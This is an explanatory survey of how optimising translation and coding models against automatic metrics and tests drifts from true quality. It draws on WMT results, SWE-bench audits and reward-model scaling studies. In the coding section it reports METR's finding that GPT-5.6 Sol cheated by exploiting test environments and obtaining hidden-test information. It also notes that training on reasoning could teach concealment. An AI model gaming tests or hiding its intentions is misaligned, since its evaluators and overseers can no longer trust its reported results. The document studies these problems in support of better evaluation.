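| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
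|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues offer three explanations for why the rating did not rise. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the gain in BLEU may have been too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people consider a good translation. The first two are plausible. From the phrase-based system to the first neural one, the human rating rose by about 0.18 points for each point of BLEU. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise the rating by only 0.14, which could be hard to detect in 500 sentences. But a comparison of two different kinds of system is weak evidence of what reward training should achieve, and the measured rating went down.

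Much of the gain in BLEU was also possible without new training. Wu and colleagues could add rules to the search for the final translation, favouring longer sentences and sentences that covered the whole source. On development data, these rules raised the BLEU of the original system from 30.3 to 31.4. After reward training they raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2, presumably because the system had already learned not to leave things out. Reward training therefore added 1.7 points without the rules and 0.8 with them.

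Wu and colleagues left reward training out of their experiments on Google's own translation data, because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU.

### Training on a learned metric

By 2020 the case against BLEU was stronger. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) cites a study of the systems entered in a 2019 competition. Among only the few best systems, almost every automatic metric had a correlation with human ratings of about zero or below, and BLEU was among the worst.

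Shu and colleagues trained instead on BLEURT, a network that reads a translation and its reference and predicts how people would rate the translation. Its developers first trained it to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then tuned it on human ratings from 2017 to 2019. It can recognise synonyms, so in principle it closes part of the gap that the ferry example shows.

BLEURT is differentiable, but the words it reads are still discrete. Shu and colleagues got around this by ranking. For each source sentence, their program found ten likely translations and scored them with BLEURT. It then minimised

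max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

where s is the translation system's own score for a sentence, "best" and "worst" are the candidates with the highest and lowest BLEURT, and m grows with the difference between their BLEURT scores. Training continues until the system prefers the best candidate to the worst by at least m. As in GRPO, the program differentiates only the translation system's scores, and the metric just determines the direction and size of the push.

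The table compares the original systems with versions trained in this way on BLEU (smoothed to work on single sentences) and on BLEURT.

| Into English from | BLEU: original | BLEU: trained on BLEU | BLEU: trained on BLEURT | BLEURT: original | BLEURT: trained on BLEU | BLEURT: trained on BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
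| Russian | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEU hardly raised BLEU, but training on BLEURT raised BLEURT a lot. In translation from Japanese, this training raised BLEURT by 31 per cent and lowered BLEU by more than a quarter, so it seemed to have either greatly improved the system or ruined it, depending on the metric. The new translations differed from the original system's by 12 words on average, in sentences of about 26 words.

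Shu and colleagues asked online workers to compare pairs of translations from German, Russian and Japanese. The workers judged whether the translation kept to the meaning, whether it read well, and whether it left anything out (coverage). Few of them could read the source language, so they mostly compared the translations with the reference. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for all three languages together, and the rest were ties.

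| Comparison | Meaning | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BLEURT against original | 24 to 22 | 21 to 21 | 23 to 17 |
| Trained on BLEU against original | 26 to 16 | 21 to 17 | 22 to 16 |
| Trained on BLEURT against trained on BLEU | 27 to 23 | 23 to 23 | 25 to 22 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT training improved coverage but did not significantly improve fluency. They think the original systems were already fluent. The evidence on coverage is weaker than they suggest. The BLEURT system won 23 per cent of about 150 comparisons and lost 17 per cent, or roughly 35 wins to 26 losses, which could easily happen by chance. The system trained on BLEU also did at least as well against the original, although its BLEURT score had barely changed in two of the three languages. For Japanese alone, the BLEURT system won 22 per cent of comparisons on coverage and lost 20 per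 cent, and on meaning it lost slightly more often than it won. Readers therefore noticed neither the damage BLEU indicated nor the improvement BLEURT indicated.

Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had gone up sharply and BLEU had gone down. They judged 25 better than the original system's, 10 about as good and 5 worse, so training had not simply filled the output with meaningless phrases that BLEURT scored highly. But they found a weakness with rare words. In an example they constructed, changing only a basketball player's surname changed the BLEURT score considerably.

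### First by metrics, lower by readers

The largest comparison of metrics and readers comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which holds a competition every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which included 36 systems from competing teams and 24 added by the organisers. People evaluated translations for 16 language pairs.

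The organisers lacked the resources to have people read everything, so they first ranked the systems with a combination of automatic metrics called AutoRank. For most pairs it used five scores. Two came from language models prompted with GEMBA to grade each translation. The other three came from networks trained on human ratings, including XCOMET, which also marks the errors it finds. The best system gets an AutoRank of 1, the worst gets a value equal to the number of systems, and the others are placed in between in proportion to their scores.

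Tencent's system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, or Shy for short, came first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 pairs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain how they built it from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained the model on translated texts and on the outputs of larger models, then used GRPO with the reward

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

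where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a translation that loses 0.10 on BLEU but gains 0.06 on each of the other two gets a higher reward. Zheng and colleagues then trained a second model on the same reward to choose among five candidate translations or combine them into a new one. Kocmi and colleagues describe the reward slightly differently. They name a large version of XCOMET and the GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek-V3, but not BLEU.

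By either description, the reward was much like AutoRank, which used a smaller version of XCOMET and ran the same GEMBA prompt on other language models.

For 14 of the language pairs, people marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For the other two, including Korean, the score is a sum of penalties for errors, so 0 is perfect. Where the table gives a range of ranks, the systems in that range were not clearly different. The table includes human translators as one of the entries.

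| From English into | Shy: AutoRank | Shy: rank by people | Shy: human score | Best-rated other system | Its human score | Its AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.0 | 1–3 | −2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.7 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 2–4 | 88.2 | Algharb | 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 2 | 87.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 3.4 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 5 | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 1.8 |
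| Japanese | 1.0 | 8–12 | 79.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 11–16 | 3.2 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 6.7 |
| Bhojpuri | 11.5 | 19 | 1.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 1.0 |

Human raters put Shy level with the best systems only in the Korean and Italian pairs. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs, although AutoRank had placed it first only for Bhojpuri. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers did not trust the learned metrics and used only chrF++, which counts matching characters and words. Zheng and colleagues write that Shy had an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 31 directions they entered, but their table gives 11.5 for Bhojpuri.

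### Explaining the difference

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the difference "may be due to" Shy's training on XCOMET and GEMBA. They add that other systems also did better by AutoRank than with readers, and that at least some of these used metrics in training or reranking. Their explanation is a conjecture, because nobody asked people to rate a version of Shy without the GRPO stage. Without that stage, Shy might have done worse with readers. Among systems with at most 20 billion parameters and openly available weights, Shy was still the best overall and won in 10 language pairs. A model of its size would probably have lost to Gemini 2.5 Pro however its developers had trained it.

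The competition included both CommandA, a language model with 111 billion parameters, and CommandA-WMT, a version that its developers had tuned for translation on preferences between outputs and combined with reranking. People rated both versions in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better AutoRank in all eight and the higher human score in six. From English to Czech, for example, its human score was 82.6, against 76.4 for the original. It did much worse with readers in only one pair, English to Egyptian Arabic, where its human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6 even though its AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1.

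Egyptian Arabic differs considerably from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official documents. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, and that metrics that ignore the target language would probably miss this. The GEMBA prompt named the target language, but GPT-4.1 as a judge still gave Shy's translations 75.0 out of 100. The three human annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.96, so their low ratings were not one person's preference.

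The Arabic result is therefore weak evidence that training on metrics made Shy worse. Some systems that nobody had tuned on these metrics for the competition, such as the small language model CommandR7B, also scored below 4. A reward that treats standard Arabic as correct does not train a system to write Egyptian Arabic. The smaller differences, such as the one for Japanese, are better evidence of over-optimisation, but the annotators agreed much less there, with a correlation of only 0.28.

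Metrics do detect cruder mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues tested whether a system could score well on CometKiwi, one of the learned metrics in AutoRank, by copying the source text instead of translating it. The copied text scored 0.23 and the human reference 0.55.

### Bias from choosing the best candidate

A system can gain an unfair advantage on a metric without any reward training. Many developers now generate several translations and use a metric to pick one. Some pick the candidate the metric rates highest. Others use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the metric to measure how similar the candidates are and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. Eleven teams in the 2025 competition reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding.

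Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of ten candidates raises the score by about 2.2 on average. Half of that gain is better quality and the other half is lucky error. Evaluating with the same metric therefore makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, while a second metric with independent errors would show only the real improvement of about 1.1. Reward training has a similar effect, but it also teaches the system to produce the lucky errors regularly.

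When the organisers published the automatic results in August 2025, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that the ranking might favour systems that rerank and that the human ratings would replace it. They had combined several kinds of metric partly to reduce such bias. The metrics did differ. If each metric sorts the translations of a paragraph into ten equal groups from worst to best, two of the metrics put the same translation at least six groups apart in 24 per cent of cases. But combining them offers little protection against a system trained on metrics closely related to several of them. Zheng and colleagues had also used several judges and a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, two of the remedies that help with image generators.

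People again evaluate the systems in the 2026 competition (WMT, 2026). Their ratings protect the final ranking from this bias, but they don't give developers a better reward for training.

New automatic metrics may be biased even before any system is trained to exploit them. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) presents a language model that grades translations without a reference. The model gave human-corrected machine translations an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every other entry, and translations written from scratch by a person an average rank of 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished. The model may also give higher scores to text that stays close to the structure of the source, as corrected machine translation usually does. Its developers say that only human judgements can settle the question.

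### How far to trust the readers

Human ratings are also a success measure with a goal gap. In the 2025 competition, professional translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them. Kocmi and colleagues see this as a sign of how hard translation is, but add that it could reflect annotators' stylistic preferences. The systems also scored highest on fiction, possibly because annotators were asked to mark errors, and a translation without errors can still lose the author's voice.

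A researcher with translation experience checked the ratings for Serbian and found that annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. Serbian uses two alphabets, and some annotators had marked every word of a translation as an error because it was in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

The researcher then rated nine of the translations again on 40 documents and also marked passages that were especially natural and idiomatic. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed first. Shy did about as well as GPT-4.1 and the human translator, and it produced 5 of the 15 translations that had no errors. GemTrans ranked in the middle officially and made many grammatical mistakes, but it produced the most idiomatic translations, a strength that didn't show when only errors were marked. This was one person's reading of a small sample, but it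 suggests that asking readers a different question can change the ranking.

Asking readers is also slow. For English to Chinese alone, annotators made 7,524 ratings averaging 96 seconds each, or about 200 hours of work. GRPO requires a score for every translation it samples during training, so developers will continue to use automatic judges for the reward and reserve human readers for the final test.

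## Programming: when the success measure itself is the reward

A computer can check much of a program in seconds by running it, whereas a translation needs a reader to judge it. Suppose someone asks a language model for a function that removes repeated names from a list. One test gives the function "Ana, Ben, Ana" and checks that it returns "Ana, Ben". The model gets a reward of 1 if its function passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Developers call this a verifiable reward because a program computes it by a fixed rule, without a person or a trained model judging the answer. They can also use verifiable rewards for mathematics problems with known answers.

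Many programming benchmarks score models by whether their code passes tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a widely used one, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before a person fixed or added it. The model must change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct change, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The model solves the problem only if its change passes all of them.

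If p(θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ passes the tests for a problem, the expected reward is

J(θ) = average of p(θ) over all problems

This is also the expected benchmark score, so the surrogate gap almost disappears. The remaining gap comes from differences between the training problems and the benchmark problems, and from additions such as GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. The tests have no useful derivative, so developers use the score-function gradient, as in translation.

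Scores on programming benchmarks have risen quickly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports that the best models of early 2025 scored 40 to 52 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. By August 2025 the best scores were around 70 to 75 per cent, according to METR's *Research Update* (2025), and by February 2026 they had reached 80.9 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

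These scores don't show how much of the progress came from verifiable rewards, since developers also changed the models' size, data and tools. METR suggests such training may help most on work that a program can score. If so, the benchmarks would overstate how much the models have improved at other programming work.

### One attempt or eight

Even with the tests fixed, a developer still has to choose what to maximise. The average above assumes one attempt per problem, but someone who has tests can let the model try several times and keep a solution that passes. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

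1 − (1 − p)^k

and its derivative with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For a single attempt the derivative is always 1. For eight attempts it is 3.8 when p is 0.1 and less than 0.000001 when p is 0.9.

The effect on training also depends on how easily p can change. If p = sigmoid(a), as in the one-parameter classifier, the slope of p with respect to a is p(1 − p). The table shows how strongly each objective pushes a upward.

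| Chance of passing per attempt | Chance of at least one pass in eight | Push from the one-attempt objective | Push from the eight-attempt objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.090 | 0.344 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999999 | 0.090 | 0.00000007 |

The one-attempt objective gives the largest gradient on problems that the model solves half the time. With k attempts, the gradient is largest on problems that the model solves with probability 1/(k + 1) per attempt, or about 0.11 for eight attempts, and it is almost zero on problems that the model usually solves.

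The training program can estimate the new gradient from groups of eight sampled solutions. It gives a solution a score of 1 if that solution passes and the other seven fail, and 0 otherwise. The score-function gradient summed over the group is then, on average, 8(1 − p)^7 × ∇p, which is the gradient of the eight-attempt objective.

This estimate can waste a lot of computation, because the program learns only from groups that contain exactly one passing solution. These make up 38 per cent of groups when p is 0.1, but only 3 per cent when p is 0.5. Very hard problems remain out of reach with either objective. If p is 0.001, more than 99 per cent of groups contain no passing solution.

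The better choice depends on how people will use the model. If it solves a problem 90 per cent of the time, a programmer who accepts its first answer gets a faulty one one time in ten, but the eight-attempt objective counts the problem as solved. That objective suits someone who will run eight attempts and can recognise a correct one. If the tests pass some wrong solutions, more attempts make that more likely to happen. When each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a wrong solution that passes, eight attempts have about an 8 per cent chance of producing at least one.

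### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of the problems (about 82).

In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. In one, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three, so models often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed.

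The audit deliberately covered problems that models found hard, so 59.4 per cent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the 500. If models could never pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the 80.9 per cent that the best model had reached.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning described it as an addition in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions, so they had evidently been trained on them. OpenAI stopped reporting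 scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The news site The Decoder suggests a possible strategic motive, since training on benchmark material can make rival models look better.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. It had used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, found 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

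Some of these tasks are too easy to pass because their tests are weak and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents' review put the share at 4.1 per cent. A model that scores 80.3 per cent has passed 587 tasks, but only 531 are outside the group of 200 broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what strict tests required, or seen the original solution.

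The same faults would do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model would learn from them. Suppose GRPO samples eight correct solutions, but only one uses the function name the tests expect. That solution gets a normalised score of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training makes seven correct solutions less likely. If a test is too weak to catch an incomplete solution, training can make that solution more likely.

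### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass a test by getting around it. METR (2026) found this in June while measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In some cases, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

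The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of that evidence and had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

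METR did not test whether verifiable rewards caused the cheating, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But there is reason to expect these rewards to cause some cheating, because a sampled solution that passes by exploiting a bug gets a reward of 1, and training then makes that kind of solution more probable. The eight-attempt objective is especially sensitive to rare successes. Its derivative is 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.01, even if the passing solutions exploit a bug.

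Developers can give detected cheating a reward of 0, but cheating that the detector misses still earns reward. Fewer detections after training could mean that the model is more honest or that it is harder to catch. For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour. METR also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

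### Working code that maintainers would not accept

A solution can pass the tests honestly and still be unsuitable for the project. In open-source software, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. They check that it works and that other people can understand and maintain it.

METR's 2025 study gave 18 tasks from two large projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's solutions passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR then reviewed 15 solutions by hand and judged none ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these, about a third of the 1.3 hours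 that the original programmers had taken on average to do the tasks. The sample was very small, and METR's staff, not the projects' maintainers, judged the solutions.

For its March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

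METR used that 68 per cent to adjust for the reviewers' strictness. If maintainers accepted 34 per cent of a model's solutions, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Across five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

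Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others because they broke another part of the software or did not fix the reported problem. So the gap exists partly because tests can't easily measure qualities like style, and partly because the tests were incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the older Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which shows that models can improve in ways that don't raise their benchmark scores.

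METR does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which human contributors normally get, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old, so the share of code that maintainers would reject from current models could be quite different.

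### More code than finished software

Merged code becomes useful only when someone releases it and people use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

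Adopting all three kinds of tool in the study, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. But Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. In a fairer comparison that leaves those agents out, the other two kinds of tool together raised commits by about 140 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent.

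Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a simple version of their model with one stage and equal weights, this gives

output = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

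where X is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both relative to their old levels. If H stays at 1 and X rises to 2.4, output rises by 23 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also omits software that companies write for their own use, so it is weak evidence about the quality of code that passes tests. It shows, however, that a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in what users receive.

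### Better tests, hidden tests, rubrics and reviewers

Correcting the tests is the most direct remedy, but it has proved difficult. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, but the audit found that at least 82 of these were faulty. AI models have made such checks cheaper. When OpenAI's agents classified faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases.

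Hiding the tests stops a model from writing code that just returns the expected answers. METR hid them in its 2025 study and found no solution that special-cased the tests. But several agents found the original programmer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows that a model can sometimes get information about hidden tests from the test environment. Hiding tests also doesn't fix those that are too strict or too weak.

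A rubric can cover more of what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers created 150 tasks and wrote the criteria for judging solutions, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

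FrontierCode also addresses some of the faults that OpenAI found. A language model can adjust the tests when a correct solution uses a different function name. Another check runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes before the repair can't show that the repair worked. Task authors tried to pass with deliberately bad solutions, then tightened the criteria.

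One task requires a single function that prints every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output looks the same, so the solution would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored 0.

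Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. These scores can't be compared directly with those on SWE-bench, because both the tasks and the grading are harder. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, and their evidence that the grading is more accurate needs independent confirmation. They report an 81 per cent reduction, but describe it once as a reduction in wrongly accepted solutions and once as one in all grading errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that, in a later version, runs that consulted sources containing the solution also score 0.

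Human review comes closest to the decision that matters, but it is slow and reviewers disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had previously merged. The 150 FrontierCode tasks took at least 40 hours each to write, or 6,000 hours in total, and training on rubrics would need many more tasks. Such training would also bring learned judges back into the reward, because FrontierCode uses a language model to assess readability and design. In 2025, METR asked how well such judges could replace verifiable rewards on less clear-cut work. Lu and colleagues did not answer that question, because they graded finished models and did not train any on their rubrics.

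## Controlled experiments in which the true measure is known

Readers can tell that a translation system's scores have improved more than its translations, but they can't rate enough output to show when the gap began. Tracking true quality through a whole training run would take thousands of human ratings at every stage, repeated for each reward model and each amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a neural network instead of people to provide the ratings.

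The researchers treat the verdicts of one large network, the gold judge, as the truth. The gold judge labels pairs of answers, and smaller networks, the proxy judges, learn from those labels as they would from human choices. The researchers then optimise a language model against a proxy judge and score the results with the gold judge. Scoring this way costs little, so they can measure the true score as often as they like.

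### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used language models from the GPT-3 family. The gold judge had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. The model that wrote the answers had 1.2 billion in most runs and had already learned from human examples to follow instructions. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the pairs for testing.

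They optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. In reinforcement learning, PPO changes the model's parameters to raise the proxy's score. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, they computed the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

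If R is the gain in the average gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where R is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. Halving b would double the peak gain and move the peak to d = 5, which takes about 200 billion answers, so no developer would see the decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

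Both formulas are fits with no derivation, and the second can't hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But Gao and colleagues chose the first after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation, with b falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size. For best-of-n, the coefficient a also changed smoothly with size, but for reinforcement learning a single value fitted every size. More data helped too, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for its effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A proxy trained on 2,000 had a test loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through those comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

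A larger language model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers at the start and improved less, but its true score peaked at about the same divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so values of d can't be compared directly between the two methods.

One of their examples shows how uneven this is for a single question. Someone asks what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a remark about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, and the gold judge clearly has faults of its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge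 that their experiments leave out the goal gap, the difference between the labels and what people actually want.

### Replications and corrections

The formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, needed a small correction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 answers changes nothing, so the divergence is 0, but the formula gives 5.9. The formula is close when the model rarely repeats an answer.

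Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and for each proxy they found the number of answers, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 per cent.

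They also derived the rule from a simple model in which the true values of the answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

true gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence, and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of N normally distributed values with standard deviation σ lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. With N = 2pM, the data can't support a gain larger than about σ√(2 log(2pM)), however hard someone optimises.

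For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak and log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. Under either formula, returns to more data diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training one, so their rule still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

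Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories. Their judges are language models that compare two stories and write a verdict. Some write only the verdict, and others reason first. For each prompt, the model being trained writes two stories, a judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79 per cent of the votes it had not seen.

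The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that gave only a verdict on stories written by people, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the verdict-only judges trained the better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge produced a worse writer after further training had raised its agreement with the gold judge from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent. In another run, a writer trained on a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had no special training.

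Like ImageReward's test pictures, the test stories did not come from a model trained on the judge, so developers who choose a judge by test accuracy alone can choose the wrong one.

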